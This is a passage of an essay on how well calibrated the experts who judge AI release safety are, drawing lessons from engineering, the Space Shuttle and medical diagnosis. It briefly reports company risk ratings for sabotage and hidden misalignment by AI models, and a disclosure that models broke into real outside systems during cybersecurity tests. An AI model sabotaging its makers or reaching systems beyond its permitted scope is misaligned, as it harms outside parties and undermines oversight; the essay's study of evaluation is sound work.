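# Calibration of the experts who judge whether AI systems are safe to deploy

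## What it means for a safety judgment to be well calibrated

AI companies test a new model before releasing it, and someone judges from the results whether it is safe enough. An evaluator is anyone whose judgment informs that decision, whether they are company staff, an outside reviewer or a regulator. Evaluators make readiness judgments, which state in words or numbers how likely it is that a system can be released without serious harm. Like a rain forecast, a readiness judgment can turn out right or wrong, and an evaluator who makes many of them builds up a record. Evaluators are well calibrated if the probabilities in their record match how often the predicted outcomes happened, so that 80% of the outcomes they called 80% likely occurred.

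### Who judges, and what they write down

Companies do most of the testing themselves. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Mythos 5.1, the company ran most of the evaluations and also considered outside testers' findings in its launch decision. A system card is the document in which a company reports its tests of a model at release. A risk report is a company's periodic written argument about how much catastrophic risk all its models pose, including those it runs only internally. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the trial version of the company's series. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote the main text, two people reviewed it internally, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed it externally.

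In an outside review, people the company does not employ critique its evidence and reasoning. How much reviewers see varies. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff of four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". Many safety researchers thought the access fell well short of what the company had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits.

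Experts who judge AI safety usually express risk in a phrase. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) summarizes four kinds of catastrophic risk in a table. It rates both sabotage by the company's own models and help with known chemical and biological weapons "Very low but not negligible", automated research "Very low", and novel weapons "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The report does put a number on the size of the harm. For sabotage, it considers events that raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by something like half or more. But it gives no number for the probability of such an event, so a reader could take "very low" to mean one in a hundred or one in a million.

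Phrases like these are hard to use consistently. In April 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than" that of its predecessors, which gives the direction of the change but not its size. In June Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of another system card, which had listed alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its makers' intentions) as "low" when the body of the document listed it as "very low". The mismatch may have been a simple slip. Seven weeks later Anthropic deliberately raised a risk rating from "very low" to "low", and Axios reported the change in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

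Stating likelihoods in words also makes the reasoning hard to check. In the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), one central claim is that severe hidden misalignment across a broad range of situations is "very unlikely". It has four supporting claims, two worded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four can justify a stronger word than any one of them could alone if their evidence is independent, but not if they rely on the same tests. With probabilities and a stated assumption about independence, a reader could calculate whether the supporting claims justify the central one.

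On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as the mark of a notable result. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0 on a scale that runs to 4. The verdict, based on these results and much other evidence, was that the risk from known weapons is low but not negligible with safeguards in place. Somebody had to judge what the scores implied about risk, and such a judgment can be far too confident even when the tests are sound. For example, *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) explains that spotting errors planted in published laboratory protocols does not show that a model can help a user rescue a failed experiment.

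### Three reviewers and ten systems

Suppose a company releases ten systems and watches each for 90 days. Eight pass, meaning they have no serious incident, and two fail. Three reviewers had estimated each system's chance of passing beforehand. Reviewer A gave all ten 95%. Reviewer B gave all ten 80%. Reviewer C gave 95% to the eight that passed and 40% to the two that failed.

Reviewer A is overconfident, which means that A's stated confidence (95%) exceeds the share of A's judgments that prove right (80%). The 15-point gap matters because A put the chance of a serious incident at 5% per system when the rate was 20%. Anyone who weighed the benefits of release against A's figure therefore understated the expected harm fourfold. Underconfidence, the reverse error, keeps sound systems off the market and directs safety work to systems with little wrong.

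Reviewer B is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between systems, because B lacks resolution, the ability to give different probabilities to cases that turn out differently. Similarly, someone who knows only that it rains on one day in five can forecast a 20% chance of rain every morning and be calibrated, but the forecasts will not help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

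Suppose the company releases every system judged to have at least a 90% chance of passing. Using A's estimates, it releases all ten, and two do harm. Using B's, it releases none and withholds eight safe systems. Using C's, it releases eight, and none fails. If the company lowers the threshold to 75% and uses B's estimates, it releases all ten, including the two that fail. Whatever the threshold, B's estimates lead the company to release either all ten systems or none.

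Evaluators may also have to estimate quantities, such as how many working jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) users will find in the first three months. A range is the natural way to express doubt about a quantity. Someone who gives ten ranges, each with 90% confidence, should find the true figure inside about nine of them. If it falls inside only five, the ranges were too narrow, an error called overprecision. This matters to a release because companies plan for the range they are given. A team that expects between two and six jailbreaks will staff for six, and will have too few people if users find thirty.

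Moore and Healy (2008), in *The trouble with overconfidence*, argued that researchers had been using "overconfidence" to mean three different things: overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to other people, and excessive precision. Excessive precision appeared to be the most persistent. This is a problem for release decisions, where the range of uncertainty often matters as much as the best estimate.

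### The Brier score and its parts

Comparing reviewers requires a score, and the usual choice is the Brier score, which was introduced in weather forecasting in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect record scores 0, and a reviewer who always says 50% scores 0.25.

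For A, eight gaps of 0.05 and two of 0.95 give (8 × 0.0025 + 2 × 0.9025) / 10 = 0.1825. For B, eight gaps of 0.2 and two of 0.8 give 0.16. For C, eight gaps of 0.05 and two of 0.4 give 0.034.

Squaring the gaps has a purpose beyond punishing big misses. Say a reviewer privately believes that a system will pass with probability p, and reports q. The score the reviewer should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

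The reviewer controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when q equals p, so reviewers minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The unsquared gap lacks this property because a reviewer who believes 80% would expect a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 80% but only 0.20 for reporting 100%, which rewards exaggeration.

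A single number still leaves open what a reviewer got wrong. The meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), and forecasters have used the split ever since:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution term + base-rate term.

Computing the three terms starts with grouping the judgments by stated probability and finding the share of systems in each group that passed. The calibration term, which meteorologists call "reliability", is the squared gap between the stated probability and that share, averaged over all judgments, and smaller is better. The resolution term is the squared gap between the group's share and the overall share, averaged in the same way, and larger is better. The base-rate term, which meteorologists call "uncertainty", is the overall pass rate times the overall failure rate, here 0.8 × 0.2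 = 0.16. It measures how mixed the outcomes were and does not depend on the reviewers' judgments.

| Reviewer | Calibration term | Resolution term | Base-rate term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 95% for all | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.1825 |
| B: 80% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| C: 95% for eight, 40% for two | 0.034 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.034 |

C has the worst calibration term of the three. Both of the systems C rated at 40% failed, so C was underconfident about them, and the squared gap between rating and outcome is large. Scoring calibration alone would rank B first, A second and C last, nearly the reverse of how useful they were. C has the best full score because C's resolution term is as large as these ten outcomes allow.

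*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a more intuitive way to reach the same numbers. Each stated probability in the record is replaced with the actual pass rate of its group. The calibration term is how much this replacement lowers the Brier score. The resolution term is how much lower the new score is than the score from stating the overall pass rate every time. For A, every 95% becomes 80%, which lowers the score by 0.0225. For C, 95% becomes 100% and 40% becomes 0%, which gives a perfect score of zero.

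That zero is suspect, because we can't be certain that the next two systems C doubts will fail. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* explains that terms computed from a sample overstate what recalibration could achieve, so an assessment based on them alone will mislead. Some of C's apparent resolution may be due to luck.

A regulator can correct an expert's poor calibration after the fact if the record is long enough. If A's 95% judgments have always come true 80% of the time, the regulator can read 95% as 80%. Poor resolution can't be corrected this way, because A's numbers contain nothing that separates one system from another. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split between calibration and resolution to proper scoring rules in general and proves that being better informed, in a precise sense, improves the resolution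 term. An outside reviewer who sees only the company's own summary might still be well calibrated, by staying close to the base rate, but will struggle to pick out the system that is going to fail.

Evaluators can be ranked by Brier score only if they judged the same systems, or systems of similar difficulty, because the score includes a base-rate term. If 99 systems in 100 pass, a reviewer who gives every system a 99% chance of passing scores 0.0099, far better than C, with no insight into any of them.

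### Hard questions and easy ones

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions, but their overconfidence shrinks on easy ones and often turns into underconfidence. This is called the hard-easy effect.

Moore and Healy found that on difficult tasks people overestimated their own scores but believed they had done worse than others. On easy tasks they underestimated their scores but believed they had done better than others. Moore and Healy explain this without assuming vanity. People have imperfect information about their own performance and even poorer information about everyone else's, so their guesses fall between the actual scores and what they expected beforehand, with guesses about others staying closer to the expectation. Suppose someone expects to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz that turns out to be very hard. They score 2, but guess that they scored 3 and that others scored 4. On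 a very easy quiz, the same person scores 9, but guesses that they scored 8 and that others scored 7.

Sorting questions by how many people answered them correctly automatically produces some of the effect, because nobody can be underconfident about a question that everyone gets wrong, or overconfident about one that everyone gets right. This is a reason for caution in explaining the effect psychologically, but anyone who has to act on the stated confidence faces the same gap between confidence and accuracy, whatever its cause.

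Readiness judgments include both easy and hard questions. Whether a minor update to a familiar model will cause a serious incident within 90 days is easy to judge if such updates almost never do, while whether a new model could replace the scarce experts needed to design a novel weapon is hard. If a regulator tried to correct for overconfidence by subtracting ten percentage points from every stated chance of passing, A's score would improve from 0.1825 to 0.1625, but B's would worsen from 0.16 to 0.17 and C's from 0.034 to 0.036. A correction has to fit the person and the kind of question, which requires a record of how each person has done on each kind.

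### Where the comparison with weather breaks down

A weather forecaster gets a new case every day, but Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, which gives only two to four verdicts a year on each kind of risk. It is hard to judge calibration from so few verdicts. If A's 95% had been exactly right for each of the ten systems, and the systems failed independently, there would still have been about a 9% chance of two or more failures, so A may just have been unlucky.

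A weather forecaster knows by midnight whether it rained, but evaluators may wait months to learn whether a safety judgment was right, or never find out. Anthropic (2026) searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems, and disclosed three in July 2026. In August it found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. That case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone who had made a final assessment of January's tests after 90 days would have recorded no break-ins. Safeguards can also fail without the public knowing. Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters switched off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and the public learned of it only that August.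 The absence of known incidents is still evidence, and reviewers use it. METR (2026) agreed that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but added that it would have been less sure had the model not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such a judgment is partly a forecast and partly an observation, and a fair scorer would have to separate the two.

A probability that a release will be safe means little unless the evaluator specifies which version it covers, for which users, and over what period. Forecasters predicting tomorrow's rain all judge the same event, but evaluators of an AI system may not. The system changes after the verdict as the company adjusts its safeguards, users find new purposes for it, and other software gives it new capabilities. There may also be more than one version on release day. Anthropic, for example, sells the same underlying model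 as Claude Fable 5.1, with strict limits on biology and cybersecurity, and as Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser limits, to vetted customers.

Unlike a rain forecast, a safety judgment can also change the outcome. In the example, the company released all ten systems regardless. A real company that heard "40%" from a reviewer it trusted would probably hold the system back or repair it first, and nobody would learn whether the original would have failed. The record would then lack the reviewer's most valuable warnings and consist mostly of systems the reviewer had approved.

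Finally, unlike weather forecasters, safety evaluators may depend on the company whose models they judge. Staff evaluators work for a company that earns money when a model ships, and outside reviewers may need that company to give them access. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported open questions about the independence of outside testers even as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their use. These incentives don't always determine the rating. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its own rating of misalignment risk. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the choice in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), pointing out that the company's argument led to "very low" but that it had chosen "low" because it had become less certain.

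A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best choice only for evaluators who care more about their score than about whether the system launches. An evaluator can believe a system is 80% likely to be safe and write 95%, and a bad score afterwards will not show whether the evaluator misjudged the system or misreported their belief.

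## Engineers: predictions and failure estimates checked against outcomes

Engineers often have to judge whether something will hold before people depend on it, and researchers have occasionally recorded such judgments in advance and checked them against outcomes. Evaluators at an AI company may have reasons to slant their answers, but the experts in one of the oldest engineering exercises had no product to launch, so that exercise comes close to testing judgment alone.

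### Seven engineers and an embankment

In the mid-1970s Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers, who specialize in soil and foundations, to predict how high a test embankment could be built before the clay beneath it failed. Each engineer also gave a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it, though three or four would have if the engineers had been well calibrated.

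If the seven ranges were independent, like coin flips, the chance of seven misses would be 1 in 128. They weren't independent, because all seven engineers were predicting the same embankment on the same clay. If the clay was unusual in a way that soil tests didn't detect, they would all miss together. Asking more people doesn't solve this problem. In 1989 the Malaysian Highway Authority invited thirty consultants to predict the height at which a trial embankment would fail. It failed at 5.4 metres of fill, but this was still only one event. Measuring calibration properly would take dozens of embankments, and hardly anyone pays to build that many and load them until they fail.

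In *The Twenty-Seventh Spencer J. Buchanan Lecture* (Texas A&M University, 2019), the engineer Gregory Baecher used the Hynes and Vanmarcke exercise to illustrate the wisdom of crowds. When some experts guess too high and others too low, their average can be close to the truth even if every expert's range misses it. A company that polls several reviewers may therefore get a more accurate best estimate even if none of their individual ranges is reliable. Baecher also plotted 65 of his own probability judgments against what happened and found that he was overconfident too.

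Predictions made before the event are rare in this field. Van and Barends reviewed a set of conference papers that compared calculations with measurements in *General Report of Technical Session 3B*, and found that almost all the calculations were made after the measurements. Even then, engineers were satisfied if the two agreed to within 10% to 50%. *Numerical prediction of the IJkDijk trial embankment failure* (2015), however, reports that the organisers of a Dutch experiment held a prediction competition before they brought full-scale dykes to failure.

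One Dutch result is more encouraging. *On the reliability assessment of a controlled dyke failure* used soil statistics to calculate failure probabilities for a historic dyke, which were consistent with the point at which it gave way. But the study again covered only one dyke, and it tested a model based on plenty of soil measurements rather than an engineer's stated confidence.

### "90% sure" in software projects

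Software projects produce many more outcomes, because each consists of dozens of activities whose hours can be counted. In *Better Sure than Safe*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken searched more than 100 projects at six organisations for effort ranges they could check. About 30% of the projects had ranges for individual activities. Only three had logged the actual hours in a form that allowed a comparison, so in nearly all the others nobody could have checked how accurate the ranges were.

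In those three projects, developers gave a minimum and a maximum for 49 activities, with the true figure meant to be very unlikely to fall outside that range. The ranges contained the true figure 21%, 33% and 44% of the time. In thirteen student projects, which covered 195 activities and used explicit 90% ranges, the average was 62%. The students may have done better because they had learned about overconfidence in class, or because nobody expected narrow ranges from beginners.

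The professionals' estimates of total hours were fairly good, off by only 6% to 15%, so a manager who looked only at the totals would have had little reason to worry. But one project would have needed ranges more than eight times as wide to reach a 90% hit rate. The width of a range was also not significantly correlated with accuracy, so a manager could not treat a narrow range as a sign of a solid estimate.

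Jørgensen and colleagues then hired 20 professionals from a company and asked them to estimate, from the specification, how many hours a project would take. The company had already finished the project, in about 2,400 hours, but none of the participants knew of it. Only two of the 20 individual 90% ranges contained the true figure, and both came from engagement managers, who deal with contracts and customers, rather than from project managers or software developers. One developer was 90% sure that the job would take between 110 and 400 hours. When the participants discussed the project in teams of four, two of the five team ranges contained the true figure. The teams' ranges were no wider than the individuals', but their best estimates were higher.

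The developers did worst despite having the most technical knowledge. Jørgensen and colleagues suspect that the developers split the project into tasks and overlooked some, whereas the less technical staff compared it with whole past projects. This is plausible, but the experiment involved only five people in each role and one project, which might have taken a different number of hours if the company had repeated it.

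A crude rule would have captured the true figure more often than the professionals' own ranges did. NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory advised its managers to use a range from half the estimate to double the estimate once the requirements were complete. That range would have included the true figure for eight of the 20 individual estimates, instead of two, and for four of the five team estimates. The rule doesn't depend on how confident the estimator feels, though its range would still miss the true figure when the best guess was 220 hours.

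A stated confidence level may mean very little. Jørgensen and colleagues split 105 students into four groups and asked them to estimate a programming task and give a range at 50%, 75%, 90% or 99% confidence, depending on the group. If the 50% ranges were right, the 99% ranges should have been about four times as wide. The median widths were 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7 times the estimate. Each student saw only one level, and most would probably have given a wider range for 99% than for 50% if asked for both. But an evaluator writing a safety report is also usually asked for only one level, so a company that asks for 95% confidence may get the same range it would have got for 50%.

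Some of the overprecision is a response to what managers like. One developer told the researchers that a very wide range would look like "a total lack of competence". To test this, Jørgensen and colleagues showed 37 software professionals the records of two imaginary developers who had both claimed 90% confidence. One gave narrow ranges that included the actual hours in three of five tasks, and the other gave wide ranges that included them in four. 35 of the 37 preferred the developer with the narrow ranges, even though they could see the actual hours and many of them thought the other developer knew more about the uncertainty.

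This overconfidence can be reduced. In another experiment by Jørgensen and Teigen, it disappeared when estimators received a range and judged how likely it was to contain the true figure, which spared them from proposing an embarrassingly wide range themselves. Feedback also helped. Twelve professionals learned the true hours after each of 30 tasks, and the share of their ranges that contained the true figure rose from 64% on the first ten tasks to 81% on the last ten, still short of the 90% they claimed.

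Jørgensen (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic software development effort estimates*, later proposed judging estimators by how informative their ranges are, provided the ranges are calibrated. Under this standard, the preference for narrow ranges makes sense only when comparing estimators whose ranges contain the actual effort as often as the estimators say they will.

### Oil, and what expertise changes

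In 1976 E. C. Capen reported tests in which his colleagues in petroleum engineering gave ranges for quantities they were unsure of. According to AAPG Wiki, a reference work for petroleum geologists, he found that people typically place far too much confidence in the ranges they set. *How Good an Estimator Are You?*, on the programming blog Coding Horror, gives a rule of thumb from a similar quiz that ranges with a claimed confidence of 90% are right about 30% of the time. The few people whose ranges contained seven or eight answers out of ten tended to apologize for having made them too wide.

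General-knowledge quizzes might exaggerate engineers' overconfidence, since they test engineers outside their field. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, tested this by asking information technology professionals and university students about both the industry and the university, so that each group was expert on one subject and novice on the other. Experts and novices were about equally overconfident. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth, which should have made them contain the right answer more often, but they were also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out. Experts are still worth asking in such cases because their best guesses are better, but their 90% ranges are no more reliable than a novice's.

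In 2015, four decades after Capen's tests, the petroleum engineer Duane McVay complained in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology* that the industry had changed little. His article, *Industry Needs Re-Education in Uncertainty Assessment*, cites an estimate that the average development over the previous 15 years had delivered only 60% of the value promised at approval. That figure compares results with promises, not with stated probabilities, and it may reflect optimism as much as narrow ranges. McVay mainly blames incentives. Engineers win budgets and approvals with confident forecasts, the results can take decades to arrive, and by then the forecasters have often moved to other jobs. He recommends routinely comparing forecasts with results and counting calibration in pay and promotion.

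### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, on the Shuttle fleet's 25th mission, killing its crew of seven. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the Rogers Commission report on the accident, compares the probabilities that people at NASA gave for losing a Shuttle and its crew. Managers estimated about 1 in 100,000, and working engineers about 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

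These numbers could already be checked against past flights. NASA's range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable if the early flights of new designs were left out, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. The Shuttle used two such rockets as boosters, which doubled the risk per flight. NASA officials objected that the earlier rockets were unmanned, and that the probability of success for a manned vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

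The spread of estimates was just as wide for the Shuttle's main engines, which had not caused the accident:

| Who gave the estimate | Chance that the engines cause a mission failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

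Engineers did not always give sober estimates. Rocketdyne's engineers knew the engine intimately, but their employer sold it, and their estimate of the risk was about 30 times lower than that of the engineers at Marshall. The one person from outside both organisations gave the highest estimate. This is the pattern one would expect if a stake in a product lowers people's estimates of its risk, but four estimates can't establish a rule, and the sources surely had different information.

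Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, but he couldn't tell from the estimates which was right. The managers may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success to keep the money coming, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they and their engineers hardly communicated. Calibration training might help a manager who believes the figure, but not one who reports it without believing it.

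Feynman was more certain about how NASA had persuaded itself to accept known faults. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints, though the design allowed for no erosion. On one flight the erosion was a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman argued that if a beam in a new bridge cracked a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge would have no safety factor, even if it was still standing.

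The standard for the engines' turbine blades weakened in a similar way. At first NASA wanted two samples to run without failure for twice the time it was certifying. It eventually certified the blades for 1,375 seconds at full power, although inspectors had already found cracks at that running time. Then some argued that a crack didn't count as a failure unless the blade broke. This is perhaps the most useful part of the appendix for evaluators of AI systems, because a probability of passing means less each time someone relaxes the definition of a pass.

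NASA handled the Shuttle's flight software differently. An independent group tested it as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error found at that stage as very serious. By the time of Feynman's review, the group had found only about six such errors in all the programming and reprogramming. Feynman considered this system excellent and warned against management's suggestions to cut back the tests.

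### How the Shuttle estimates compared with the losses

NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. The fleet flew 135 missions in all, so about 1 in 67 ended in the loss of a Shuttle. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 on every flight, as managers estimated, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it would have been almost 40%. The two losses all but rule out the managers' figure and are consistent with the engineers'.

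But the engineers' figure, though the more cautious one at NASA, was probably about ten times too low for the early flights. Near the end of the program, NASA analysts recalculated the risk at each stage using knowledge gained from 30 years of flights. They put it at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next 16, and 1 in 90 by 2011, according to a newspaper account relayed in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011). *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) has a version of the same analysis that puts the risk at 1 in 12 for the first flight.

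Risks of 1 in 9 and 1 in 10 per flight imply an average of 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights, and there was one. At those risks, one loss or none would happen about a quarter of the time, so the flight record neither contradicts nor confirms such high estimates. They come from a model built by analysts who knew how both accidents had happened.

The Shuttle program's manager, John Shannon, was too generous when he said that there had been no way to know the real risk at the time, because someone at NASA who looked for a high estimate could have found one. Doubling Feynman's 1 in 50 for mature rockets, to account for the Shuttle's two boosters, gives a risk of 1 in 25 per flight from the boosters alone, and requires no special knowledge of the Shuttle. In early risk analyses, Weatherwax estimated the risk at 1 in 35, while Wiggins put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

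A run of successful Shuttle flights made the danger easier to dismiss without reducing it. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and that it fell substantially only after the accidents exposed them. Twenty-four safe flights in a row are weak evidence of safety, since they would happen 38% of the time even if the risk on each flight were 1 in 25. Some weeks of public use without a major incident are likewise weak evidence that an AI model is safe, especially if the feared event is rare.

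The case has weaknesses as evidence about engineers in general. Feynman studied these estimates because a Shuttle had blown up. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 78% chance that the first 25 missions would all succeed, and then no commission would have asked anyone for an estimate. Many other programs may have had managers who were just as confident and happened to be right, but whose estimates nobody investigated. Feynman also interviewed engineers after the accident, when it was easier to give a high estimate of the risk than it had been before.

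### Risks missing from the calculation

In the Texas A&M University lecture, Baecher advised never asking experts directly for the probability of a rare event. He thinks it is usually better to build a model and ask them for the quantities that go into it. An engineer who has no feel for the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 may still have a good sense of how often a valve sticks. But a model includes only the failures that someone thought of.

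Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure how much this leaves out. They estimate that the actual risk before the 25th Shuttle flight was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found at the time. For nuclear reactors, they count three accidents with core melting in about 15,000 reactor-years, or 1 in 5,000. The Reactor Safety Study, the first full analysis of its kind, had predicted 1 in 20,000. The comparison is rough, because the prediction was for American reactors and two of the three accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, happened elsewhere. Benjamin and colleagues judge that only Fukushima came from a risk the analysts had recognized.

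For rockets, they compared early failure rates with later ones. The Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed under extreme time pressure, had an initial failure risk about ten times the risk from known causes. The ratio was about three for the American Atlas, a moderately rushed design, and close to one for Delta. Delta's builders had started from an older rocket, Thor, which failed in five of its first ten launches, and replaced the parts that proved unreliable.

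## Clinicians: confidence, diagnosis and predictions of trial results

Doctors judge new cases every working day, so within a year or two a busy clinic can measure how often the judgments they call "90% likely" turn out to be correct. Medicine is therefore better suited to measuring calibration than soil engineering, where an experiment may consist of a single embankment. Medicine also has a close parallel to the decision to release an AI system. Before a clinical trial, experts judge from earlier tests whether a new treatment will work, and they usually find out later whether they were right.

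### Pneumonia in an outpatient clinic

In *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981) compared physicians' estimates of the probability that patients at an outpatient clinic had pneumonia with the patients' chest X-rays. According to Dawson (1995), in a review of research on medical judgment titled *Cognitive Limitations and Methods for Improving Judgments*, patients had pneumonia only 20% of the time when the physicians put the probability at 90%. For such patients, an estimate of 90% gets an average Brier score of 0.65, far worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

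The physicians were sensitive to how much the presence or absence of each symptom should count, and they appeared to use base rates correctly. Their estimates of the probability of pneumonia were far too high but still informative, so a clinic that knew their record could interpret an estimate of 90% as 20%.

The physicians erred on the side of caution by overestimating a danger. Dawson describes a bias that might explain this, in which people inflate the probability of an outcome they would regret missing. He reports the same tendency with sore throats, where experienced physicians put the chance of a streptococcal infection at 62% on average, when 8% of the patients had one. An AI evaluator who dreads missing a dangerous model might also overestimate the danger, while one who wants the launch to go ahead might underestimate it.

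Doctors may also give a high probability to mean "I would treat this". Christensen-Szalanski, in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, found that most physicians had a cutoff probability above which they acted as though the patient had pneumonia. Using a cutoff is rational, but the cutoffs differed widely, so two physicians who agreed on the probability could treat the same patient differently. Similarly, if two reviewers disagree about releasing an AI system, their recommendations alone won't show whether they disagree about the risk or about how much risk is acceptable.

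A more recent survey of 553 American practitioners suggests that the problem persists. AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says* reports that attending physicians, who have finished their training, put the chance of pneumonia after a positive X-ray at 95%, when the evidence supports 46% to 65%. They put the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram at 50%, when the evidence supports 3% to 9%. The survey used written scenarios, and the reference answers came from an expert panel's reading of the literature, but errors by the panel are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

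Doctors don't always overestimate the chance of pneumonia. Medical Xpress (2013) reported that in a European study of patients with an acute cough, general practitioners were good at ruling pneumonia out but missed most cases at the first assessment. But ruling out a disease is easy if few patients have it.

### When accuracy falls and confidence doesn't

In 2013 Meyer and colleagues gave 118 general internists four written cases, two easier and two harder. The physicians saw each case in four stages: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results and definitive test results. After each stage they listed up to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence was 7.2 on the easier cases and 6.4 on the harder ones.

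A colleague who hears a confidence rating of "about 7 out of 10" from one of these physicians can't tell whether internists get that kind of case right more than half the time or one time in 17. If the ratings are read as percentages, the physicians were overconfident by 17 points on the easier cases and 58 points on the harder ones, which is a large hard-easy effect.

Low confidence is supposed to make a doctor order another test or call a colleague. In this study, more confident physicians asked for fewer additional tests. *Bold and Wrong*, an article from the malpractice insurer CRICO, reports that the physicians wanted more reference material for the harder cases but generally did not seek more tests or consultations. An AI company that relies on its evaluators to ask for more testing when they feel unsure has the same weakness, because they may feel about as sure of an unfamiliar system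 as of a routine update.

The researchers used only two hard cases and chose them for their difficulty, so 5.8% is a poor guide to ordinary practice. The physicians also may not have meant 70% when they gave a rating of 7. But other studies have found the same pattern with less extreme cases. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (2023), interns' accuracy fell from 65% on easy cases to 40% on difficult ones, and their confidence fell from 6.3 to 5.4 out of 10. Differences in confidence explained 18% of the variation in accuracy on the easy cases and 2% on the difficult ones.

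Dentists and dental students did no better in *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* (2025). Across seven cases, their average confidence stayed between 6.1 and 7.2 out of 10, while the share of correct answers ranged from 35% to 70%. The case that most of them got wrong was not the one they were least confident about.

Asking experts how hard a case is may be more useful than asking how confident they are. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience in Facial Melanoma* (2025), doctors' accuracy in judging spots on the face roughly matched how difficult they rated the case, but did not seem to follow their confidence. Some groups reached 100% accuracy on spots they rated as easy, even though they described themselves as "not confident". This evidence comes from comparing many small groups, so it is only suggestive.

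Disagreement can sometimes reveal overconfidence even when the right answer is unknown. In *Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty and Resource Consumption on Therapeutic Strategies* (2025), 127 physiotherapists diagnosed three virtual patients with back pain. On the easy case, 94% chose the same diagnosis, and average confidence was 76 out of 100. On the medium case, only 44% chose the most common diagnosis, and average confidence was 62. If only one diagnosis was right, at most 44% of the physiotherapists were right. If a confidence of 62 meant a 62% chance of being right, the group was overconfident by at least 18 points. The same check would work for experts reviewing AI systems, who may never learn whether a verdict was right. If ten of them are each 90% sure and they split evenly between two incompatible conclusions, at least five are wrong.

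*Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, a small dermatology study, suggests that the failures on hard cases occur because doctors need much the same knowledge to recognize a doubtful diagnosis as to make the right one. For example, a doctor who has never heard of a rare disease can't suspect that they missed it.

### What doctors believe about their own errors

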